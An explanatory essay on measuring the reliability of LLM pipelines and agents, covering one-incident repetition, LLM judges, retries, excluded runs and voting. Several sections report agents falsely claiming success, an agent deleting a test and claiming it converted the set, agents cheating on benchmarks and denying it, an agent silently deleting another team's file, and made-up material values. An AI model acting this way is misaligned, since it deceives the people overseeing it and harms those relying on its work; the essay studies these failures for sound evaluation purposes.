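At a temperature of 0.7, the score would normally vary somewhat, especially because any difference in the diagnosis goes into the prompt for the plan. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that, in a test of whether models refuse requests, a single response at that temperature matched the verdict from five random seeds 92.8% of the time. Drammeh's score has far more possible values than a refusal verdict. A pipeline that got its usual score in 95% of runs would have only a 0.3% chance of getting it 116 times in a row.

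Constant scores don't prove a mistake, and the single-call scores were nearly constant too. The published averages and standard deviations are consistent with 113 of the 115 single-call runs scoring exactly 0.400 and the other two averaging about 0.57. Drammeh calls the single-call version inconsistent and the three-call version deterministic, but if the scores did follow this pattern, the difference is two unusual scores versus none. If both versions were equally likely to produce unusual scores, both would come from single-call runs about a quarter of the time. The large gap between the two average scores is much better supported than the claimed gap in consistency.

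There are at least four explanations for the constant scores, and more than one may be true.

| Explanation | The model's raw replies | The action lists that the grader scored |
|---|---|---|
| Every model call used the same random seed | Identical, or nearly so | Identical, or nearly so |
| The scoring is too coarse to register differences | Different | Different wording with the same score |
| Code supplied the text of the actions | Different | Identical, and found in the program's source |
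| The model strongly prefers one answer to this prompt | Very similar even with different seeds | Very similar |

A seed is the number that starts a random-number generator. Hydari and Iqbal show with a toy sampler that two generators with the same seed make the same draws, so they pick the same tokens if everything else matches. Drammeh set a seed of 42 in the program that starts the runs, but doesn't say whether that program passed it to the model. The two unusual single-call runs are some evidence against a shared seed, but they don't rule it out. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that even a self-hosted open model can give different text with identical settings.

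Coarse scoring certainly explains part of why the scores are identical, because an action can change several words without gaining or losing a pattern or moving to another overlap band. It may not be a sufficient explanation, since every run would also have to produce the same mix of specific and vague actions.

Systems built on small models commonly use code to supply some of the text. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) describes an incident system with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose tests include replacing unsuitable model output and falling back to a safe response. Drammeh does not describe the three-call pipeline as doing this. The code that combines the answers is meant only to assemble them, and Drammeh lists fallbacks for failed agents among the things to add before real use.

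The sample plan includes version 2.3.0, but that number isn't in the printed prompts for the diagnosis or the plan. It first appears in the prompt for the risk assessment, which comes after the plan. TinyLlama may have guessed that 2.3.0 came before 2.4.0, the printed prompts may be shortened versions of the real ones, or code may have added the number.

The response times don't show which of these explanations is right. They could vary because some replies were longer, or because the machine was busier during some runs. At about 40 seconds each, the 231 counted runs would take 2.6 hours one after another, but Drammeh reports 25 to 30 minutes for the entire test. Running several at once would explain the shorter total and might also explain the uneven times.

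Drammeh gives the address of a public repository for the code and trial outputs. Someone could settle the question by comparing the 116 raw replies from each of the three calls with the final action lists, checking the requests to the model for a seed, and reading the code that assembles the brief. It would also help to rerun the test with a different seed each time and to give the grader a few deliberately bad plans to see whether the score changes.

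The cause of the zero variance affects whether it would survive a change of model. Drammeh attributes it to the structure of the pipeline and so expects it to survive a move to larger models. If it comes from a fixed seed, it may well not survive. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls fixing the seed brittle because it works only on exactly the same model.

### Repeating one case and sampling many

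Even if all 116 replies were independent and excellent, they would cover only one incident. As in the refund example, extra repetitions can't reduce the uncertainty about cases nobody tried. Wang accepts that repeating a fixed set of questions is enough when the set is all that matters, as in a driving-theory test whose questions are public. A fixed set isn't enough for outages, because nobody knows in advance which one will come next.

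Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models on 99 programming problems with two prompts, five times each. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems, so the later runs mostly repeated the result of the first. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval for the typical model by only 14%. Treating all the runs as independent made the interval about half as wide as it should have been for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for a claim about the same 99 problems.

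The typical correlation between two runs on the same problem was 0.744. If outages behaved like those problems, 116 runs of one incident would be equivalent to about 1.3 independent runs under the effective-sample-size formula. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3, and a higher temperature would probably lower the correlation. But even a correlation of 0.3 would be equivalent to only 3.3 independent runs.

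They recommend running each problem two or three times to find out how much the results vary, and using the remaining runs on new problems. Drammeh could have used about the same number of runs to test 38 incidents three times each. If those were chosen at random and the pipeline handled all of them, the upper bound on the share of incidents it always fails would be 7.6%, compared with 95% when only one incident is tested.

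Broader tests suggest that the choice of incident matters a great deal. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) gave agents 90 different incidents on a live system, with three runs per incident. A repair counted only if the fault was gone and the system had recovered. The agents repaired between 40.4% and 78.5% of incidents, depending on the model, the agent and whether unrelated disturbances were present.

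One of them, Stratus, both diagnosed and repaired 63.7% of incidents taken from earlier benchmarks, but only 17.9% of new kinds of incidents, such as hardware faults and several failures at once. In an incident with intermittent disk errors, Stratus and the coding agent Claude Code wrongly blamed the application's own code in every run, and no run suggested checking the disk.

Real incidents also overlap. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduced about sixty faults into a live system over an hour and scored agents on grouping the alerts, locating each fault and repairing it in time. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. The agents in these two studies had a much harder task than writing advice about a known incident, and newer models would probably do better. The scores don't predict how Drammeh's pipeline would perform elsewhere, but they are a good reason not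 to assume that success on a failed login update carries over to a disk error.

### From these runs to a service guarantee

In all 116 runs on this incident, the three-call pipeline produced advice that the grader scored as specific. The single-call version did so in 2 of 115 runs, and chance can't explain a gap that large. If the model wrote the scored text, the study shows that a very small model can produce much more specific advice when someone breaks up the task and asks for the right things.

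It doesn't show which of those two changes helped. Both prompts call for specific commands, but only the planning prompt also calls for version numbers and configuration parameters. Commands and version numbers are two of the patterns that earn full marks for specificity, so the planning prompt comes close to describing the grader's criteria. A fairer comparison would put the same requests into both prompts.

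Drammeh also argues that a score of 0.692 with no variance lets a provider commit to consistent quality. But the same paper acknowledges that all the runs used one scenario, no human checked the scores, and the comparison with an engineer used simulated times. Drammeh replies that the improvements in specificity and correctness are so large that they probably reflect the architecture and not the scenario. However, a large effect on one incident doesn't show that the system would do as well on others. A service guarantee would have to cover whatever incidents arrive, and Drammeh's own estimate of savings assumes 100 of them a month.

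The paper's practical advice is more careful than its argument about guarantees. Drammeh recommends running the pipeline alongside human operators without acting on its output, testing it on three to five incident types from the company's own systems, and keeping a person in charge of safety-critical decisions. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly says that agents should get more authority only after tests at that level of authority show recovery and acceptable side effects. The 116 runs tested the pipeline's advice, so at most they support using it in an advisory role.

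Drammeh scheduled a second phase for early 2026, with at least five kinds of incident, larger models, and 10 to 15 engineers rating 50 runs without knowing which version produced them. Results from that phase would be far more useful for judging reliability than another thousand runs of the login incident. Even so, if the pipeline succeeded on five randomly chosen incidents, the upper bound on the share of incidents it can't handle would still be 45%. The engineers' ratings would test whether a score of 0.692 means usable advice, but if the three-call outputs are word-for-word copies, the engineers will be rating the same advice repeatedly.

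## Agents and graders that report success when the task has failed

Drammeh's grader at least applied one fixed rule to every run. In many tests the agent grades its own work, because the harness counts a run as a success when the agent stops and reports that it has finished. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) compared such reports with manual checks. Mini-SWE-Agent reported success in every run with each of three models, but the checks confirmed success on 9%, 20% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the model.

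### What the agents reported and what they had done

Each task pairs an open-source project with a software analysis tool, such as one that searches for bugs. The 35 pairs match each of four C and C++ tools with five projects, and each of three Java tools with five others. An agent has to install the tool, build the project, run the tool on it and leave evidence of the analysis. It can use up to five hours, 120 steps and $2 of model calls. Bouzenia and colleagues tested four agents with four models each and ran every task three times.

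They first did all 35 tasks by hand and kept the results as a reference. Then they reran the setup each agent had left behind and compared its output with the reference. The expected files had to exist, and the output had to refer to the right project and contain real results, such as warnings about the project's own code. One person did most of this checking, on one of the three runs per task, and nobody measured how often a second checker would have agreed.

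| Model used by Mini-SWE-Agent | Runs the agent reported as successes | Tasks verified by hand |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 100% | 9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 57% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 87% | 63% |

The first three rows cover 315 runs with no reported failures. If those reports were true and the runs independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.95%. Someone checked 105 of those runs and found that 71% had failed. Gemini-3-Flash, the only model in the table with reported failures, had the best verified result.

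Agents often reported success falsely because they stopped too early. Some confirmed only that the tool could print its version number. Others ran it on a toy example, or built the project and skipped the analysis. None of these steps raises an error that would reveal the failure.

In *From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues, 2026), models controlled a robot in a simulated household. DeepSeek V3.1 reported success in all 311 runs of a task to put objects on a shelf and all 306 runs of a task to swap two objects. The simulator's data on where the objects ended up confirmed every run of the first task but only 75.5% of the second. The model's reports alone would not have revealed this difference. The system also saved each report in a memory that later runs could search, so a run could retrieve a failed plan labelled as a success. Shaji and colleagues think this may be why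 another model got slightly worse at swapping objects as its memory filled up.

In a smaller test from 2026, a developer ran a browser agent 160 times, with 20 runs for each combination of four tasks and two models. The agent never reported a failure in these runs. A check of the final web page showed that it had claimed success in 91 runs that failed, and in five more it ran out of steps without reporting an outcome. Both models logged in to a website correctly every time, and both failed a counting task at least 18 times out of 20. When the developer cut off the login session halfway through, one of the models reported the failure in 18 of 20 runs. This suggests that the agent reported obvious failures but missed less obvious ones, although one developer's test on four tasks is limited evidence.

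### How often a failure comes with a claim of success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines the problem in a much larger set of runs. Advani defines a false success as a case where an agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the database or other environment shows that it has not. A grader that relies on the agent's claim will record a false pass.

Most of the data comes from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers and a program checks whether the final state matches the required one. Advani collected 9,876 published runs by eight model families, and 1,730 of the runs had failed. A text-matching program sorted the failures by the agent's last message. Its labels agreed with human labels in 91.5% of the 200 cases Advani checked.

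| Domain | Failed runs | Claimed success | Admitted failure or handed over | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

(The paper's introduction gives a range of 44% to 52% for airline and retail.)

In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can act on the system. In telecom, the simulated customer can also check the state, so a customer whose phone still doesn't work can contradict the agent before the conversation ends. That would explain the low figure, but Advani doesn't claim it is the cause. Telecom is the only domain of this kind, it produced just 15 false successes, and its tasks differ from the others in more than one way.

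The share of failures that came with a claim of success also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which is trained to reason at length before answering. Advani found that its reasoning often contained arguments that an action should have worked, when the model could have checked whether it had.

These percentages are shares of failures, and false successes made up about 6% of all 9,876 runs. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. In one session, the agent deleted a test it couldn't convert, then said it had converted the set. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since Zhang counted only severe cases and many of those sessions presumably succeeded.

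In Advani's second benchmark, AppWorld, false reports of success can be counted without interpreting the agents' messages. Agents operate simulated apps for email, payments and shopping, and write "success" or "fail" to a database when they stop. In 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with an entry, the agent had written "success". This figure excludes runs that ended without an entry and two agent designs that wrote "success" every time they finished. The models were old, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the rate for current agents could be quite different.

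### Why a check of the final state changes the count

An agent usually bases its report on the same information as its actions. If it misread a page or never noticed that a payment had not gone through, the same mistake that led it to end the task will lead it to report success. Looking in the database provides evidence that asking the agent for a summary does not.

The tester should choose the success condition before the run, hide it from the agent, and read the state by a route the agent cannot alter. For the hypothetical refund pipeline, the condition could be that the payments table contains exactly one new refund, for the right amount, to the right customer. A weaker condition, such as the refund tool returning without an error, would be met even if the agent paid the refund twice.

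Even a good state check covers only the final state. Advani cites Cao and colleagues, who found that the agent had broken a required procedure in 27% to 78% of the reported successes on an earlier version of tau2-bench. Code can also consistently check the wrong thing, as the word-overlap score for incident advice did, and a simulation can pass every physics check while modelling the wrong system.

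### Using a model as the grader

Many tasks produce text that no database query can check, so testers often use another model to grade it. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) used GPT-4.1 as the judge. It received a question and an answer, without a reference solution, and graded the answer in a single call. Mouzouni knew which answers were wrong, so the experiment directly measures how often this judge passes a wrong answer.

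| Model that answered | Benchmark | Wrong answers the judge approved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | MMLU (academic subjects) | 38% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | MMLU | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | MMLU | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | HumanEval (programming) | 93% |
| GPT-4.1 | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94% |

The 94% is imprecise because only 32 answers were wrong, and the judge could not run the code in the programming test. These were also single answers from models now well behind the best, so a current judge of agent runs may have different error rates.

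In the first three rows, the same judge on the same benchmark approved more of the errors when a stronger model had made them, a pattern that probably holds elsewhere. A stronger model's mistakes may be more convincing, and in the third row GPT-4.1 was marking its own answers, so it may have repeated its own misunderstandings. A company that upgrades its pipeline but keeps the old judge could therefore record fewer failures partly because the judge misses more of them. Calling the same judge repeatedly doesn't help much. On another benchmark, a majority vote over up to 20 calls lowered the approval rate only from 73.6% to 72.8%.

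Advani tested five judges on transcripts of whole agent runs, using AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5. The best combination of judge and prompt scored 0.64, and giving that judge the full task requirements did not raise its score. Judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished. Newer judges may do better, but a judge that reads only the transcript still can't check the database.

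A simple classifier, trained on word patterns in runs with known results, scored 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. A team that reviewed the 10% of runs ranked most suspicious would find 72% of the false successes using the classifier and 13% using the best judge. However, half of the runs the classifier flagged were real successes, and its score fell to about 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or vice versa. It is therefore more useful for choosing which runs to review than for grading them.

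A judge can also work inside the pipeline. Bouzenia and colleagues built their own agent, which must submit its evidence to a separate model call before it can stop. This judge doesn't see the agent's reasoning, and if it rejects the evidence, the agent has to keep working. In a single pass through the 35 tasks, the agent reported 34 successes, of which 31 were real. Without the judge, it reported 27, of which 24 were real.

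The judge clearly helped, but the agent falsely claimed success three times both with and without it (assuming that the agent had reported every verified success). Those false claims made up three of the 11 failures without the judge and three of the four with it. The numbers are tiny, but the higher share makes sense because the judge gets the agent to fix the failures it can recognise, leaving those it can't. A final grader that relies on the same evidence and the same model will probably miss those too.

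### The upper bound when the grader misses failures

Suppose a grader marks a share $f$ of real failures as passes. A pipeline with true failure rate $p$ then produces a recorded failure in only $p(1-f)$ of its runs. The 95% upper bound after $n$ runs without a recorded failure is the value of $p$ that solves

$$\bigl(1-p(1-f)\bigr)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = \frac{1-0.05^{1/n}}{1-f}$$

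This is the ordinary bound divided by the share of failures the grader catches. The table applies it to the 300 refund runs, using the lowest and highest rates from Mouzouni's experiment and two smaller values for comparison.

| Share of failures missed, $f$ | Upper bound after 300 clean runs | Clean runs needed for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99% | 299 |
| 0.10 | 1.1% | 332 |
| 0.38 | 1.6% | 482 |
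| 0.94 | 17% | 4,992 |

Even if a grader misses 38% of failures, the company can make up for that with fewer than 200 extra runs. The bound becomes much weaker only when $f$ is close to 1. An agent that reports success whatever happens has $f=1$, and the formula then gives no bound, so Mini-SWE-Agent's 315 reported successes provided no evidence of reliability.

The calculation assumes that the grader is equally likely to miss any failure. If it catches most failures but always misses refunds in the wrong currency, $f$ is 1 for that kind of failure, and no number of runs will reveal it. The company would have to measure $f$ separately for each kind of failure it cares about.

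### How to measure what the grader misses

One method is for the company to mix runs it knows to be wrong with ordinary ones and count how many of the wrong ones the grader passes. It could take a successful refund run and delete the payment from the database, leaving the transcript unchanged. Other planted runs could have the wrong amount, the wrong customer or a duplicate payment.

Suppose the company plants 50 failures and the grader passes five. The best estimate of $f$ is 10%, which gives an upper bound of 1.1% after 300 clean runs. But $f$ could be higher than the estimate. To keep 95% confidence overall, the company can allow a 2.5% chance of error in each half of the calculation. The upper limit on $f$ is then 21.8% and the upper limit on the rate of recorded failures is 1.22%, so the bound becomes

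$$\frac{1.22\%}{1-0.218} \approx 1.6\%$$

If the grader had caught all 50, the same method would give 1.3%.

Planted failures are a useful test of a grader only if they resemble real ones. Empty replies are easy to catch, so almost any grader would look good on a test full of them. Failures from earlier versions of the pipeline are better test cases. It also helps if someone who didn't write the grader chooses them, since whoever wrote it will tend to think of failures it already covers.

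The other method is for people to review a random sample of the passes. Reviewers should not see the grader's mark or the agent's closing summary, because a confident summary might sway them as it swayed Advani's judges. The sample should also include some known failures, to keep the reviewers alert and to measure how many of these failures they miss.

Such a review measures the share of passes that are false, which differs from $f$, the share of real failures that the grader misses. Suppose an earlier version of the refund pipeline had 20 recorded failures and 980 passes in 1,000 runs. Reviewers check 98 of the passes and find two that are false, which suggests about 20 false passes in all. Adding the 20 recorded failures gives about 40 real failures. The grader missed half of them, so $f$ is around 50%. This estimate is rough because it is based on only two false passes.

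Review is simpler when every run passes, because the share of passes that are false is then the failure rate, and nobody needs to know $f$. If reviewers find no failures in 60 randomly chosen refund runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 4.9%, however poor the grader is. If they check all 300, find no failures and miss none, the bound is 0.99% again. Checking 300 refunds against bank records would take perhaps a few days, which seems reasonable for a claim that customers will rely on.

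### Passes earned without doing the task

An agent can pass the grader's test without doing the task. The test may check only part of the result, or the harness may leave the answer where the agent can find it. A bug in the harness can also record a pass when the agent has done nothing. When the agent exploits a flaw like these, researchers call it cheating or reward hacking.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 runs on a cybersecurity benchmark, covering 22 models, 23 tasks and three versions of the prompt. With the ordinary prompt, agents passed 41.5% of the time on average, but 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, so they solved only 26.1% of the tasks legitimately. Only the legitimate passes are evidence of the skill being tested, though 26.1% may understate that skill because some agents that cheated might have been able to solve the task.

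Earlier audits had found far less cheating. One by NIST, for example, found it in 0.3% of the logs from the Cybench benchmark. Kouremetis also notes that Anthropic reported pass rates close to 100% on Cybench for Claude Opus 4.6 without auditing the runs for cheating.

Telling agents not to cheat helped, but even with the strictest prompt they cheated in 8.5% of runs, down from 33.0%, and eight models still passed tasks by cheating. For four models, one of the warnings led to more cheating. Asking agents afterwards whether they cheated isn't dependable either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it.

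Cheating rates differ widely between current models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives figures of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between models mean little.

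In one run Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. A grader that measured only free space would have passed that run.

If a 4.1% rate carried over to the refund test, about 12 of the 300 runs would involve cheating, and the grader would have passed all 12, since the record contains no failures. The real number could well be lower, because Gray Swan's scenarios may give agents more opportunities to cheat than refunds do. Finding out requires reading the transcripts.

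Cheating can also spread when agents see each other's work, which makes false passes cluster. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was any earlier work to copy. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Rejecting the cheat only partly helped, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. Testers can prevent this spread between runs by starting each run in a clean workspace with no access to earlier submissions.

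### Correct work marked as failure

Graders also reject good work, as in the CORE-Bench case, where an answer was marked wrong for missing a few decimal places. Agents can also report their own successes as failures. In one of Bouzenia and colleagues' runs, Mini-SWE-Agent analysed the curl project and correctly found three warnings. It then treated its environment as broken because of a leftover status message, and the run was recorded as a failure. Another agent, ExecutionAgent, reported success in 30% of its runs with GPT-5-nano, while the manual check found 40%. That gap may not be a grading error, because the 30% is an average over three very uneven rounds and the 40% comes from only one of them.

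False passes and false failures can cancel out, so a judge's overall pass rate can be close to the true accuracy even when many of its individual marks are wrong. On 125 questions about film recommendations, Mouzouni's judge approved 73.6% of GPT-4.1's answers, and the true accuracy was 75.2%. But the judge approved about 24 of the 31 wrong answers and rejected about 26 of the 94 right ones, so it marked only 60% of the answers correctly.

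The refund company's grader is probably not too strict, since it passed all 300 runs. If it rejected just 1% of correct runs, even a flawless pipeline would have only a 4.9% chance of a perfect record. The grader could be accurate, or so lenient that it passes nearly everything. Planted failures are the quickest way to find out which.

Developers can also inflate the success rate when they repair graders. They tend to investigate failures, find that some of the work was correct, and loosen the rule that rejected it. If nobody checks the passes as carefully, every correction raises the score, and the pipeline can approach 100% without getting any better. Developers can avoid this by giving reviewers equal numbers of passes and failures, shuffled and with the grades hidden.

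## Retries, votes and what counts as one run

Even when every run is graded correctly, the success rate depends on what testers count as one run. Many pipelines retry a step (one stage of the task, such as looking up an order) when the first reply is unusable, so one run can contain several failed attempts and still succeed. The pipeline makes these retries itself, in use as well as in testing. If a tester restarts a failed pipeline by hand, that is a new run, and the first run still counts as a failure.

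### One log, five success rates

Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, tested a pipeline that answers questions in three steps. One model call names the people, places and things in the question, a second collects facts about them, and a third writes the answer. Each reply must be structured data that follows set rules. For example, an answer can have at most 400 characters, and an identifier must begin with a lower-case letter, so "888_7th_avenue" is invalid.

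A program checks each reply. If it finds a broken rule, it sends the error message back to the model and asks again, up to three times. If the fourth attempt fails, the run ends. Verma ran this pipeline 973 times with nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| What is counted | Passed | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 2,871 of 3,997 | 71.8% |
| First attempts at a step | 2,192 of 2,896 | 75.7% |
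| Steps, after any retries | 2,871 of 2,896 | 99.1% |
| Runs that finished all three steps | 948 of 973 | 97.4% |
| Runs with the seven models that always finished | 737 of 737 | 100% |

Every row is accurate. The last row shows a perfect record over 737 runs, although 215 attempts within those runs failed. Its seven models were also chosen after the results were in, and the runs cover only 80 different questions.

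The failure rate over all attempts, 28.2%, isn't typical of the nine models either. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 878 of the 1,126 failures, and without it the rate is 9.3%. All 475 of its first attempts failed because it wrapped its data in code-block markers, which the prompt had forbidden and the checking program could not read. About half passed on the second attempt.

In 55% of Haiku's wrapped replies, the data inside also broke a rule, usually a length limit, but the program reported only that it couldn't read the reply. All 24 of Haiku's unfinished runs ended on a text that had been too long in all four attempts.

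The program checked only the form of the replies. Verma did not score whether the facts or answers were true, so a made-up reply in the right form would pass. None of the five rates measures how often the pipeline answered correctly.

### What a retry loop can repair

If attempts at a step fail independently with probability $q$, all $r$ attempts fail with probability $q^r$. With a 10% failure rate and four attempts, that is one in 10,000.

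Real attempts are rarely independent. Haiku failed 66.1% of its attempts, so independence would predict that 19% of its steps would fail four times in a row. Only 5% did. The error messages probably helped with most steps, while a few had a fault that came back every time. (Verma never retried without sending the error message, so the data can't separate the effect of the message from the effect of another try.)

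As with the judge inside Bouzenia and colleagues' agent, the loop repairs only the failures that its check catches. Suppose an attempt is right with probability $a$, wrong in a way that the check misses with probability $c$, and otherwise wrong in a way that the check catches. If the pipeline retries until the check passes, the probability that the final result is silently wrong is

$$\frac{c}{a+c}$$

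If 80% of attempts are right, 15% are wrong and caught by the check, and 5% are wrong and missed, retrying until the check passes leaves 5.9% of final results wrong. The retries raise the share of correct results from 80% to 94%. But every run now finishes with a result that passes the check, so a tester who relies on the same check will record a 100% success rate and miss all the remaining failures.

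In *PDE-Agents*, Adhikari, Noorsumar and Jensen (2026) describe a pipeline that sets up and runs heat-flow simulations. They write that retries raise its success rate from 85.4% on the first try to 97.8% in the end. However, the first figure is a share of tasks, while the second is 1,339 successes in 1,369 simulation runs, 805 of which came from an automated sweep through different settings.

Their breakdown by task allows a fairer comparison. The agents completed 85.4% of tasks on the first try and 10.3% after more than one try, and they gave up on the other 4.3% after a single failure. By this measure, retries raised success from 85.4% to 95.7%, which is still a large improvement.

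The log copied a task's latest run number onto all of the task's steps, so a task that needed three tries looked the same as one that worked on the first. Adhikari and colleagues recovered the true number of tries by counting calls to the simulation program.

They also tested several versions of the pipeline on 50 tasks each. One version, which had to consult a materials database before every simulation, failed 12 tasks, seven of which succeeded on a rerun. They then added a rule that restarts the agent once if it stops early without producing a simulation, and failures fell to three. In two of those, the agent used up its allowed steps on database queries, and in the third it ran out of time, so another attempt under the same limits would probably have failed too.

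A version without the database completed all 50 tasks. Ten of them involved fictional materials whose properties the agent could not know, so it made up values. For one material it chose a thermal conductivity between 0.15 and 0.35 when the true value was 312. These runs counted as successes because the simulation finished. A retry loop that responds to simulation errors would not have caught the made-up values, because they caused no errors.

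### Runs left out of the count

Testers can also retry from outside the pipeline and then report only the runs that worked. In *Beyond Generalist LLMs*, Borman, Wandabwa and colleagues (2026) compared their own specialist system with two general coding assistants, Cline and Roo, at turning a diagram of a business process into a working agent. They wanted ten working agents from each system for each of ten processes, 300 in all. They made 371 attempts, 71 of which produced no working agent, and then tested the 300 that worked.

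| System | Tries needed for 100 working agents | Share of tries that worked | Test cases handled exactly by the working agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 117 | 85.5% | 57.7% |
| Cline | 117 | 85.5% | 48.6% |
| Roo | 137 | 73.0% | 38.1% |

An agent handled a case exactly if it made all the prescribed tool calls, in order, and no others. Multiplying the last two columns gives a rough estimate of the chance that a single try produces an agent that handles a given case exactly. That chance is about 49% for the specialist system, 42% for Cline and 28% for Roo.

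Borman and colleagues counted repairs only for tries that succeeded. The specialist system's 100 working agents needed no repairs, while the other systems' agents needed about two each, but another 17 tries with the specialist system failed outright. Anyone who keeps trying until they have 100 successes, and reports only those, will have a perfect record whatever the failure rate.

Borman and colleagues disclose these exclusions, and the 300 agents are an appropriate sample for measuring how well working agents perform. But they are not suitable for testing the paper's claim that the specialist system produces a correct agent in a single pass, because they leave out the roughly one pass in seven that produced no working agent.

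Leaving out failures can reverse a comparison. Adhikari and colleagues compared a version that had to query a database with one that had no database. On the tasks it finished, the version with compulsory queries scored 0.801 for the accuracy of its material properties, while the version without a database scored 0.796. If the first version's three unfinished tasks count as zero, its score falls to 0.752 and it comes second. Adhikari and colleagues publish both figures.

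The best version of the agent retrieved similar earlier simulations before it started, and it completed all 50 tasks. In a later test, the same version began with no earlier simulations to retrieve and completed 88 of 100. The published quality gains from that test cover only 33 of the 40 tasks with ordinary materials, those that the agent completed on both attempts.

Some exclusions are fair. Before the analysis, Verma set a threshold of 30 runs, treated any configuration with fewer as a pilot, and left it out. One excluded pilot tested GPT-4o-mini on financial questions, where 13 of 28 attempts (46%) failed, compared with 13.6% on general-knowledge questions. Verma still lists the pilot's results, which are useful to anyone planning to use that model on financial documents.

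It is fair to exclude a run only if the problem came from outside the pipeline and would not occur in use, such as a power cut in the test laboratory or a tester loading the wrong file. Timeouts at the company that hosts the model don't qualify, because customers will experience them too. Neither do runs that hang for more than an hour, like the one Drammeh left out of the incident-response averages. Testers should write the exclusion rule before they start and apply it to successes as well as failures.

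Suppose the refund company started 305 runs, excluded five and reported 300 successes. If the exclusions were fair, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.99%. If all five were failures, the bound is 3.4%. The company can let readers judge by publishing how many runs it started, how many it excluded and why, and the success rate with and without the excluded runs. It should also report the share of runs that needed no retry and the average number of attempts per run.

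### A million steps without an error

Voting is another way to use several attempts, and it doesn't need a check that recognises wrong answers. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves. Models that tried to write out a whole solution had done well with up to five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate dropped to zero.

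Meyerson and colleagues used a separate model call for each move. The prompt contains the current position, the previous move and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. The model returns the move and the resulting position, which goes into the next call. No call includes the earlier history, so the prompts stay short.

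For each move, the program collects votes by asking the model repeatedly until one answer is ahead of every other by $k$ votes. Meyerson and colleagues set $k$ to three. The program discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since both are signs of confusion. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about once in ten, compared with about once in 1,000 for shorter ones.

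Discarding these replies doesn't make the result look better than it is, because the program applies the rule without checking whether a reply is right and would apply the same rule in real use. It does cost money. With GPT-4.1-mini, a small model even at the time, the pipeline made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

### How the voting rule reduces errors

Suppose only two answers receive votes, and each vote is independently correct with probability $p$. If the correct answer wins after $w$ wrong votes, it must have $w+k$ votes of its own. Any particular sequence of such votes has probability

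$$p^{\,w+k}(1-p)^{w}$$

Now swap every vote in the sequence. The wrong answer wins instead, and the probability is

$$p^{\,w}(1-p)^{w+k}$$

The first probability is $\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k$ times the second, whatever $w$ is. Every winning sequence for the correct answer has one mirror image like this, so the total chances of winning have the same ratio. One of the two answers always wins in the end, so the chance that it is the correct one is

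$$P = \frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}$$

With a 1% error rate per vote, the correct answer is 99 times as likely as the wrong one to get any vote. Each extra vote in the required lead therefore divides the chance of a wrong decision by about 99.

| Required lead $k$ | Chance of a wrong move | Expected wrong moves in the puzzle | Chance of a flawless puzzle | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
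| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% | 4.1 |

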